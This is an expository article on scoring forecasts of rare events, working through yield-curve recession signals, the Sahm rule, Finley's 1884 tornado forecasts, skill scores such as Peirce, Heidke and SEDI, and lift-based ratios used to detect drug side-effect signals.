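Lahiri and Yang conclude that ROC analysis severely overstates how well the spread predicts recessions, and they measure the overstatement by the gap between 25% and 64%. They also use this overstatement to explain a puzzle that Rudebusch and Williams raised in 2009, that professional forecasters seemed to ignore the yield curve although standard regressions showed that it predicted recessions well. Lahiri and Yang argue that at a recall of around 90%, the spread's precision is too low to make it attractive.

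Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated classifiers of five quality levels on balanced and imbalanced data and recommended precision-recall plots for the imbalanced case. The guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also favours them for skewed data, because a low false alarm rate can still mean many false alarms.

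Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, think that rarity does not inflate the ROC area (AUROC). They simulated datasets of 10,000 cases in which events made up 1%, 10% or 50%, keeping the score distributions for events and for non-events fixed. The ROC area stayed constant, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. In their account, the ROC area describes the classifier itself, while the precision-recall area describes the classifier on one dataset. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also find "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and recommend it as one of four things to report for any medical model.

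The defence depends on what kind of non-events make the event rarer. Richardson and colleagues also tried adding only easy non-events, which the classifier scored far below any event, and the ROC area rose while the precision-recall area did not change. Lahiri and Yang's counts can show both effects. Suppose their sample had 20 more years of non-event days. In one version the spread behaves on those days as it did on other non-event days, and in the other it never falls to 0.91.

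| Threshold 0.91 | Actual sample | 20 ordinary years added | 20 easy years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Precision | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Lift | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Lift rises in both versions, although the rule is the same and its alarms are less reliable in one of them. The easy years are the more realistic worry for recessions, because a long expansion with a steep yield curve adds thousands of days that are clearly not just before a recession.

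Precision-recall areas are just as hard to compare when the base rate differs. Lahiri and Yang repeated their test with windows of 18 and 6 months. The area was 0.682 for 18 months, 0.585 for 12 and 0.379 for 6. A shorter window contains fewer event days, so the base rate also falls, from about 20% to 13% to under 7%. Dividing each area by its base rate gives 3.4, 4.4 and 5.7, which reverses the order. Richardson and colleagues show that this division does not make the areas comparable either, because the effect of the base rate on the area depends on the shape of the classifier's curve.

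McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. If the threshold is set at each event day's spread in turn, the ROC area is one minus the average false alarm rate, and the precision-recall area is one minus the average rule error. For the full sample, these averages are about 9% and 42%. The rule error is the false alarm rate multiplied by (1 − base rate) and divided by support, so the precision-recall area gives most weight to mistakes at strict thresholds, where there are few alarms, while the ROC area weights all mistakes equally.

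McDermott and colleagues conclude that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the ROC area or the precision-recall area. They recommend the ROC area for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, and for cases where a miss does great harm, as in early cancer screening. They recommend the precision-recall area where false alarms are the main concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

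An economist comparing the spread's record in two countries should use the ROC area, because precision-recall areas would differ between countries with different shares of recession months even if the spread worked equally well in both. A central banker deciding whether to act on an inversion needs the precision at the threshold in use, which can be calculated from the counts in the first table but not from either area.

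### A threshold that moved

Lahiri and Yang used several scores to look for the best threshold. The Kuipers score, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, is highest at a threshold of 0.91. The F-scores combine precision and recall. F2 favours recall and is also highest at 0.91, F1 weights the two equally and is highest at 0.23, and F0.5 favours precision and is highest at 0.03. (Their F0.5 values are a fifth too high because their formula uses 1.5 instead of 1.25, but this does not affect the threshold.) Each score implies a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. The Kuipers score, for example, gives identifying an event day 6.5 times the weight of identifying a non-event day. A forecaster who can state how much each error matters can set the threshold directly from that.

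The best threshold by the Kuipers score also changed over time, from 0.21 on the data up to July 1989 to 0.91 on the data up to March 2000. Only one recession, that of 1990–91, began between those dates. With monthly instead of daily data, the best threshold by F2 for the full sample is 0.65.

Some economists argue that the yield curve has lost its predictive power since the 1980s. Lahiri and Yang find no such decline at the 12-month horizon, provided the forecaster uses the right threshold. This condition weakens the finding because they chose each threshold on the same data they used to score it. A forecaster in 1989 had good reason to choose a threshold of 0.21 and could not have known that 0.91 would later look better. At the six-month horizon, they do find a clear decline after 1990.

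### Eight recessions

Daily data give 2,104 events, but only eight recessions began in the sample. Each recession accounts for 263 event days, or about twelve 22-day months. The extra days add little evidence because neighbouring days are no more independent than neighbouring months, although Lahiri and Yang prefer daily data partly for the larger number of observations.

The counts still allow a partial score by recession. At a threshold of 0.91, the rule missed only 165 event days. Each recession has 263, so the rule must have raised alarms on at least 98 days in the year before each of the eight recessions. At a threshold of 0.50, it missed 427 days, so it missed at most one recession entirely. At a threshold of zero, it missed 1,056, enough to cover the whole year before four recessions or half of the year before all eight. Recall is 0.50 in both cases, but a government would have had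 no warning of four recessions in the first case and some warning of every recession in the second.

The number of separate false warnings is harder to work out. The 3,425 false alarm days at the 0.91 threshold add up to 13 years, but they could be five long spells or fifty short ones. Some of them were also early warnings of a real recession. With an 18-month window and a threshold of 1.00, the recall of 0.87 implies roughly 2,750 hits. At most 2,104 of these can fall in the last 12 months before a recession, so more than 600 alarm days came 12 to 18 months before one. The 12-month window counts such days as false alarms, along with any alarm during a recession unless another recession starts within a year.

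Scoring by episode therefore requires some decisions before anyone looks at the results:

- how long the alarm must be off before the next alarm counts as a new one
- how early a warning may come and still count as a hit
- how late it may come and still be useful
- whether to ignore alarms during a recession

Even then, a hit can be luck. The spread fell to 0.91 or below in the year before the 2020 recession, which counts as a hit, but a pandemic caused that recession, and bond investors in 2019 could not have foreseen it.

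### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a different kind of alarm in 2019. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months, and signals a recession when the gap reaches 0.5 percentage points. According to *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024), Sahm wrote that the rule's aim was "to send out stimulus checks automatically", early enough to make a recession less severe.

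The Sahm rule is meant to detect a recession that has started, so it should be scored differently from the yield curve. An alarm two months after the start of a recession is a success for the rule, though it would be useless as a forecast. Here too, earlier alarms come with more false alarms. Wikipedia's article *Sahm rule* lists the results for three thresholds. At 0.3 percentage points, the rule signaled four recessions one or two months before they began and gave five or six false alarms. At 0.4, it signaled two recessions one month early and gave two false alarms. At 0.5, it signaled none early and gave one false alarm.

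Other labour market data do not solve the timing problem. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* compares similar measures of unemployment, job vacancies and prime-age employment, and none is reliably the first to signal a recession.

The Sahm rule's threshold also does not automatically carry over to other countries. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) describes a test by Miyahara and Betschka in 32 countries. They estimated a separate threshold for each country because labour markets differ. This is sensible, but it means each threshold is fitted to one country's few recessions.

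### The alarms of 2022 to 2024

The ten-year yield fell below the three-month yield in autumn 2022 and stayed there for about two years. Litman's *Breaking a rule that was meant to be broken* dates the return to a normal slope to January 2025. In August 2024, while the curve was still inverted, the July unemployment figures set off the Sahm rule. The three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13%, 0.53 points above its previous low of 3.60%, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*.

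The rule was only narrowly triggered. The official unemployment rate is given to one decimal place, and Wikipedia's article reports that the commentator Mike Shedlock recalculated it to more decimals and got a gap of 0.49, which is below the threshold. Just before the trigger, Hetzner (2024), in *Wall Street is worrying about the 'Sahm Rule,' which predicts recessions*, reported Sahm's view that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic could be distorting the signal. Unemployment rises when newcomers start looking for work as well as when firms lay people off. On the day of the trigger, Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, quoted her as saying that "this time really could be different".

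By December 2026 the NBER had dated no recession to this period. On 13 November 2026 the Sahm reading was 0.00 and unemployment was 4.1%, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026). That unemployment rate is almost exactly the one at which the rule was triggered in 2024. If the government had tied payments to the rule, it would have sent households money in 2024 while the economy was still growing.

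The inversion worsens the yield curve's record more when alarms are counted by day than by episode. Two years of inversion are 528 days, none of which came within a year of a dated recession. Adding them to Lahiri and Yang's counts at a threshold of zero would raise the false alarms from 604 to 1,132 and cut precision from 63% to 48%. Counted by episode, the inversion is one false warning. Days are the better unit if the response to an alarm lasts as long as the alarm, as it would for a firm that stops hiring until the curve is normal again. Episodes are better for judging how much to trust the next alarm.

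### Late labels and revised data

The NBER's committee decides whether there was a recession in 2022–2024, and it announces both peaks and troughs late. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred. Before 1979 it made no formal announcements. The table compares four peaks with their announcement dates. The dates for the later two come from the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) and *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020).

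| Peak | Announcement | Delay | The recession by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 months | a month from its end |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 months | ten months from its end |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months | six months from its end |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months | already over |

With delays like these, the committee would very probably have announced any recession that began before the end of 2025. The labels for 2026 are less certain. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports that all the main measures of employment, to which the committee gives a lot of weight, were rising by the autumn, unlike in the first half of the year. Output also grew strongly in the third quarter, and no recession appears to be under way.

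An evaluation with a 12-month window needs recession dates for a year after its last forecast. To label November 2021 as a non-event, Lahiri and Yang had to know that no recession had begun by November 2022. They finished their paper in May 2023, only six months later, and the announcement of the 2007 peak took longer than that. Their labels turned out to be correct, but the labels for the last year of such a sample are provisional.

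The input data can also be revised. Econbrowser reports that in November 2026 an annual revision lowered the growth of US industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points, while the estimate of third-quarter GDP growth rose by 0.9 points. Testing a model on today's figures gives it information that no forecaster had at the time. Treasury yields are not revised and the unemployment rate rarely is, which gives both simple alarms an advantage over models that use dozens of economic series.

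### Forecasting month by month from 1990

In a stricter test, a model forecasts each month using only earlier data. Billakanti and Shin did this in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*. They converted each of 122 monthly series into an on-off signal, which is on when the series is unusually weak by the standards of past recessions. Each signal is a simple alarm, like an inverted yield curve. A logistic regression then combined the signals, including their values 3, 6 and 12 months earlier, into a probability of recession.

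The model was trained on data from 1960–1989 to forecast January 1990, then retrained with one more month of data for each later forecast through December 2024. The test covers 420 months, 36 of them in recession, so random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.086. The comparison model, boosted trees, used the original, continuous series.

| Months ahead | Precision-recall area, on-off signals | 95% interval | Precision-recall area, boosted trees | ROC area, on-off signals | Brier score, on-off signals |
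|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.718 | 0.406–0.897 | 0.584 | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.370 | 0.154–0.641 | 0.338 | 0.861 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.398 | 0.107–0.647 | 0.351 | 0.826 | 0.087 |

The on-off signals did better than the boosted trees at every horizon, but the evidence is strong only at three months. Billakanti and Shin estimated the intervals by resampling blocks of neighbouring months. The boosted trees did better in 2.4% of these resamples at three months, but in about a third of them at six and twelve months. The intervals are wide because the 420 months contain only four recessions.

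The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a recession month and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Billakanti and Shin compare their scores with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, which is easy to beat when the event is rare. Always forecasting zero would score 0.086, slightly better than the model's 0.087 at 12 months. Always forecasting the base rate of 8.6%, which requires hindsight, would score 0.078 and beat the model at six months as well. The ROC area of 0.826 is unaffected by this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks the months. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave the ROC area unchanged.

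A different version of the model condensed the signals into eight factors and passed them to boosted trees. It scored 0.063 at six months, which beats the base rate. At 12 months, Billakanti and Shin got a precision-recall area of 0.384 using only an on-off signal for the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the Federal Reserve's policy rate, nearly as high as the 0.398 they got using all 122 series.

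They also looked at timing, which the area under a curve doesn't measure. At the three-month horizon, the on-off model's probabilities rose earlier and more sharply before all four recessions. The boosted trees' probabilities rose less readily, and at 12 months they missed the 2001 recession, rising only after it. At the three-month horizon, the trees did better in expansions, with a Brier score of 0.015 against 0.031 for the on-off model, but worse in recessions, with 0.513 against 0.222.

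Billakanti and Shin write that the definitive test will be performance in real time. Their design comes close to a real-time test but differs in two ways. They describe a single dataset ending in December 2024, not the successive versions that forecasters had at the time. They also add each month's recession label as soon as the month ends. A model forecasting in October 2008 would therefore have been trained on labels showing a recession since January, which the NBER did not announce until December.

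## Finley's tornado forecasts and the error of never forecasting

Forecasting zero in every month scored slightly better than Billakanti and Shin's recession model at 12 months ahead. American meteorologists faced the same problem in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts.

Finley's forecasts covered 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day from March to May, he used weather maps to judge whether conditions in each district would favour tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. A forecast of a tornado counted as correct if a funnel cloud passed through the district in that time. Finley reported that the share of correct forecasts was generally above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute that followed, pools the monthly totals into a single table.

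| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Finley's error was 3.4%, nearly twice the 1.8% error of never forecasting a tornado.

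Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of his alarms, compared with a base rate of 1.8%, which gives a lift of 15.4 out of a possible 55. Lift doesn't reflect the 23 of 51 tornadoes he missed, and recall, which was 55%, doesn't count his 72 false alarms. His support was 3.6%, about twice the base rate, so he raised roughly two alarms for every tornado, but support would be the same if all 100 alarms had been wrong.

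The pooled table also hides large differences between months.

| Forecasts | Alarms | Hits | Events | Lift | Accuracy | Accuracy of never forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 43 | 6 | 13 | 8.3 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 25 | 11 | 14 | 29 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8 hours | 10 | 8 | 14 | 32 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16 hours | 22 | 3 | 10 | 7.4 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

The 8-hour forecasts for May were the only group in which more than half of Finley's alarms were right, and so the only one in which he made fewer errors than he would have by never forecasting a tornado. That group had ten alarms, so the result could be luck. Some of the alarms counted as false may also have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley wrote that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts.

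### Three scores for one table

Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult. He first ignored the correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28 / 123 = 0.23. Meteorologists now call this ratio the threat score or critical success index. Because it tends to be higher for common events, Gilbert then subtracted the hits that a forecaster would get by luck. A hundred random tornado forecasts over 2,803 occasions would hit 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes on average, so the corrected score is (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.22.

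The philosopher C. S. Peirce, also writing in 1884, imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some share of the predictions and that a random guesser had made the rest. If the infallible share is i and the guesser predicts a tornado with probability r, then

recall = i + (1 − i) × r

false alarm rate = (1 − i) × r.

The Kuipers score, which Lahiri and Yang applied to recessions, is recall minus the false alarm rate. For Finley it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52. A forecaster who was infallible 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, predicting a tornado in 5.5% of those guesses, would on average produce the same table of results.

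The third score is named after Heidke, who published it in 1926, but Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had worked it out in 1888. A forecaster who issued 100 alarms at random would be right on 94.7% of occasions, since nearly all occasions are quiet. The score is the fraction of the gap between 94.7% and 100% that Finley closed, which is 0.36. Doolittle did not recommend it, as he thought that correcting mixed percentages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

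In the table, a, b, c and d are the hits, false alarms, misses and correct forecasts of no tornado, and h is the number of hits expected by chance, (a + b)(a + c) / n. The last column shows what the results would have been if Finley had forecast 500 more tornadoes and 15 of those forecasts had been correct.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Finley | 500 more alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
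| Gilbert | (a − h) / (a + b + c − h) | Beyond luck, how much do the alarms and the events overlap? | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Peirce | a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) | How much likelier is an alarm before an event than before a non-event? | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Heidke | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | How far does accuracy rise from chance towards perfection? | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The extra alarms cut precision from 28% to 7% and raise recall from 55% to 84%. Peirce's score improves because a hit adds 1/51 to it while a false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so one more hit outweighs up to 53 false alarms. When events are rare, the score is close to recall, as the Australian research centre CAWCR also notes in its worked example, *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*. Gilbert's and Heidke's scores both fall. They always rank two forecasters the same way, because G = H/(2 − H), where G is Gilbert's score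 and H is Heidke's.

Whether the extra alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Nichols made this point about tornadoes in 1890, when writing about the economic value of weather forecasts. A probability high enough for a tornado warning might be too low for an ordinary weather prediction, because a missed tornado does much more harm.

### Why skilled forecasters score near zero

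If tornadoes were ten times rarer and Finley kept the same recall and false alarm rate, Peirce's score would still be 0.52, but Heidke's would fall from 0.36 to 0.07 and Gilbert's from 0.22 to 0.03, because false alarms would far outnumber hits. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses Peirce's score as its main measure of yes-or-no forecasts for this reason.

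In practice recall usually falls too, because it is harder to predict exactly where and when a more extreme event will strike. Peirce's score then falls along with the others. For example, a forecaster might always issue as many alarms as there are events and have a recall equal to the fourth root of the base rate. Because the numbers of alarms and events are equal, precision equals recall and Heidke's score equals Peirce's.

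| Base rate | Recall and precision | Lift | Gilbert | Peirce and Heidke | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 5.6 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 32% | 32 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 178 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

At a base rate of 0.01%, the forecaster's alarms are a thousand times as likely as a random guess to be right. That takes a lot of skill, but Gilbert's score for this forecaster is only 0.05. Lift has the opposite fault, since it grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

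The last column is a response to this problem. Stephenson, Ferro and colleagues developed scores that look at how fast recall shrinks as events become rarer, instead of at recall itself. Ferro and Stephenson's symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), from 2011, combines recall H and the false alarm rate F:

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[FH(1 − F)(1 − H)].

The index is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. When H and F are both tiny, the factors 1 − F and 1 − H are close to 1 and can be ignored, so the index becomes (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H). In the illustration, F is close to the base rate and H is the fourth root of the base rate, so ln H is about a quarter of ln F and the index approaches 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6.

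Developers of AI weather models have adopted the index. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023), which describes a model for extreme rain and wind, reports it because the threat score tends towards zero for extreme events. *PARDIG* (2026), which covers satellite rainfall estimates, reports values above 0.55 for rain of up to 25 mm an hour.

Finley's SEDI is 0.75, which looks excellent even though 72% of his alarms were wrong. The 500 extra alarms would raise it to 0.79. Like Peirce's score, SEDI depends only on recall and the false alarm rate, so it has the same weakness, and a reader needs another figure to spot excessive alarms. *PARDIG* also reports the frequency bias, the number of alarms divided by the number of events. Finley's was 2.0, and the extra alarms would raise it to 11.8.

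### Thresholds that rarity does not move

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, looked at rarity from the side of the threshold. An analyst with a model that gives scores between 0 and 1 often picks the threshold that maximises some measure, such as F1. Nikolopoulos argues that for rare events many measures push this threshold towards 0 or 1, where the model either always raises an alarm or never does. The paper proposes a family of measures that avoid this, of which the main one is

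recall / (α × false alarm rate + 1 − α).

The analyst sets α between 0 and 1 to express how much false alarms matter. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so it cannot affect the best threshold.

Nikolopoulos tested the idea on simulated scores. The scores of events and non-events overlapped noticeably in the moderate setting and hardly at all in the strong setting. The base rate ranged from 1% to one in a million. Each simulated dataset had 100 events, or 20 at the rarest levels, and as many non-events as the base rate required. Nikolopoulos drew 2,000 datasets for each combination and found the best threshold for every measure.

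| Measure | Best threshold, moderate | Best threshold, strong |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.55 to 0.99 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.24 to 0.60 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| New measure, α = 0.5 | 0.39 on average | 0.48 on average |

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between alarms and events. Balanced accuracy averages recall and the share of non-events without an alarm, so it ranks thresholds exactly as Peirce's score does. The thresholds for the new measure varied, but their standard deviation was only 11% of the average in the moderate setting and 18% in the strong one.

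The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the score at which events and non-events are equally dense, which does not depend on the base rate. For the distributions in the simulation, that score is about 0.39 in both settings. The paper classes balanced accuracy as stable in theory, yet the threshold moves by more than 0.5 in its simulation. The movement must come from estimating the threshold on 20 or 100 events, so part of the drift in the other measures may also be noise.

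The drift in F1 is real, but it is not necessarily a fault. If a miss and a false alarm each do a fixed amount of harm, a forecaster whose scores behave the same way at every base rate should require stronger evidence as events become rarer, because a larger share of the alarms will be false. Nikolopoulos avoids this conclusion by assuming that the harm from a miss is inversely proportional to the base rate. That might hold for a bank regulator, who would be alarmed by a single default in a supposedly safe portfolio. It is hard to defend for tornadoes, because a tornado does no more damage in a quiet year than in a busy one.

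The paper's second test used real loans. A model estimated each borrower's probability of default, and 6.6% of the 45,000 borrowers in the test set defaulted. Nikolopoulos then removed defaulters until the rate was 0.1%, leaving 42. Across these datasets the best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, while the best threshold for the new measure averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on α. But the model's probabilities stayed the same as defaulters were removed. With only 42 of the 2,986 defaulters left, a forecast of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 1.4%, so a sensible lender would use a much higher threshold.

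Correct probabilities would remove most of the difficulty. A forecaster should raise an alarm if the probability of the event times the loss from a miss is greater than the probability of no event times the loss from a false alarm. If the loss from a miss is 20 times as large, the threshold is a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. As events become rarer, the probabilities fall but the threshold doesn't change. For the same ratio of losses, Nikolopoulos's method gave a threshold of about 1%, because it gives recall and the false alarm rate equal weight however rare events are.

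### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast. Forecasting a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every one of Finley's occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. Good forecasts are also sharp, meaning they move away from the base rate when the evidence allows. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) refers to the usual principle of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

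A single score can reward both qualities. The Brier score, the squared-error measure that Billakanti and Shin reported, is the most widely used, according to Yates. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over all occasions. Lower is better for both. Both are also proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q. The expected Brier score is

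p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p.

Finley gave no probabilities, but he could have. A tornado followed 28% of his alarms and 0.85% of his other forecasts, so he could have announced those two figures as his probabilities. They are scored on the same data they come from, which makes their scores slightly too good. The last column of the table is the Brier score on the 51 tornado occasions alone.

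| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier score, tornadoes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.0182 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 1.8% every time | 0.0179 | 0.091 | 0.96 |
| Finley's alarms as 100%, the rest as 0% | 0.0339 | infinite | 0.45 |
| Finley's alarms as 28%, the rest as 0.85% | 0.0153 | 0.068 | 0.73 |
| 90% every time | 0.795 | 2.26 | 0.01 |

Always forecasting 0% gets a Brier score equal to the base rate, here 0.018, which looks very good on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. As with the recession models, the fair comparison is with always forecasting the base rate, and Finley's two probabilities get a Brier score 14% lower than that forecast does. This reduction equals the square of the correlation between forecasts and events, which Doolittle proposed as a measure in 1885.

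The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. If a single tornado follows a forecast of 0%, the score is infinite whatever the other 2,802 forecasts were. That is a reasonable penalty for calling a tornado impossible, but it means one badly wrong forecast can decide a comparison between two models.

The last column shows the danger of scoring only the disasters. The forecaster who announced 90% every time comes out best, despite being badly wrong on all 2,752 occasions without a tornado. When only the events count, a forecast of probability q scores (1 − q)² on each one, so forecasters minimise their score by announcing 100%, whatever they believe. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. It arises whenever critics review the forecasts made before a tornado or a financial crisis and praise whoever gave the strongest warning. To avoid it, evaluators have to score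 every occasion, or choose cases without regard to either the outcomes or the forecasts, for example by taking every day in April.

### American tornado warnings today

The US National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's dataset *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*. These warnings are much more specific than Finley's forecasts. A local office issues one when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one (Congressional Research Service, *Tornadoes*, 2025), and the warning covers the likely track of a single storm.

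The National Weather Service aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, keep false alarms to at most 71% of its warnings, and give an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. It measures detection by averaging, across tornadoes, the share of each tornado's track that was under a warning. Between the fiscal years 2011 and 2022, it met the false alarm goal in nine of the 12 years and consistently missed the other two goals, according to Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*.

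Finley detected 55% of tornadoes, and 72% of his alarms were false, which is within a percentage point of today's goal for false alarms. His task was easier in one respect, because a tornado anywhere in a district over 8 or 16 hours made his alarm correct, whereas a modern warning covers a single storm.

NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* lists yearly "accuracy" figures between 2008 and 2019 that include 57%, 61% and 64%. These figures are actually recall, because the remainder up to 100% is the share of events without a warning. The comparable figure for Finley is his recall of 55%, not his accuracy of 96.6%.

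The official measures do not count the storms and hours that correctly got no warning, and there is no obvious way to count them. Without that count, we cannot calculate the base rate, and therefore cannot calculate lift, the Peirce score or the Heidke score. The threat score needs only hits, false alarms and misses. A service that exactly met both goals would have a threat score of about 0.26, compared with Finley's 0.23.

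After 2011, detection rates and lead times fell, while the false alarm figure improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that after that spring's tornadoes, including the one in Joplin, Missouri, forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings because they wanted to reduce false alarms. The problem persists. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Gerard (2026), a former government meteorologist, described a tornado in New Mexico that October that was clear on radar but had no warning.

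The averages also combine weak and strong tornadoes. About 97% of tornadoes are rated below EF3 on the damage scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. Bewley and colleagues found that since 2008 the service had met its lead-time goal for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher, even though it has missed the goal for tornadoes as a whole since 2011.

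## Drug side-effect signals from spontaneous reports

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm they suspect it caused. These spontaneous reports do not show how many people took the drug without harm, so drug regulators, like the tornado warning service, lack a count of the cases in which nothing happened. Regulators instead look more closely at a side effect if it makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of all reports.

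Programs search for such pairs in large databases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had more than 7 million drug reports by spring 2014, according to its white paper on data mining. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held 36 million in August 2023.

### Observed and expected reports

For each pair of a drug and a side effect, the program counts the reports that mention both. This is the observed count, O. The expected count, E, is the number of joint reports there would be if the drug and the side effect were unrelated:

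E = reports of the drug × reports of the side effect / all reports.

The ratio O / E is the lift of the rule "if a report mentions the drug, it mentions the side effect". The base rate here is the side effect's share of all reports, not its share of patients.

*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for semaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes and obesity sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. Of 36,172,078 reports in VigiBase, 30,527 concerned semaglutide and 77,266 mentioned suicidal thoughts. If the two were independent, about 65.2 reports would be expected to include both. The observed count was 94, which gives a lift of 1.44.

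Regulators want to know whether semaglutide and suicidal thoughts are connected, and of lift, support and error, only lift helps answer that question. The rule is a very poor classifier, since it is wrong for 99.7% of semaglutide reports and finds only 0.12% of the reports of suicidal thoughts. That doesn't matter here, because nobody wants to use it to predict who will have suicidal thoughts.

Many studies report one of two close relatives of lift. In the notation of the two-by-two table, where a is the number of joint reports,

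proportional reporting ratio (PRR) = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

reporting odds ratio (ROR) = (a / b) / (c / d).

The PRR and the ROR compare the drug's reports with the reports of all other drugs, whereas the expected count in lift includes the drug's own reports. For semaglutide, all three ratios are 1.44, although Schoretsanitis and colleagues print an ROR of 1.45. The ratios diverge when one drug supplies a large share of a side effect's reports. If 1,000 of a million reports concern a drug, 200 mention a side effect and 100 mention both, the lift is 500, the PRR is 999 and the ROR is 1,110. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the PRR with the drug and the side effect exchanged, which gives 555.

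### One report against a hundred

Suppose drug-event pair A has one report against an expected 0.01, and pair B has 100 reports against an expected 10. Pair A has a lift of 100 and pair B a lift of 10, so a list sorted by lift puts A first. But if the drug and event in each pair were unconnected, A would still have a 1% chance of getting at least one report, while B's chance of getting 100 or more would be below one in 10⁶⁰.

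The simplest remedy adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. Pair A falls to 1.5 / 0.51 = 2.9, while pair B falls only slightly, to 100.5 / 10.5 = 9.6, so the order reverses. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every ratio towards 1, most strongly where there are few reports. Tan and colleagues get the same 2.9 from a Bayesian model, which starts with an assumed distribution for the true ratio (the prior) and updates it with the data. Their prior is equivalent to adding half a report observed and half a report expected.

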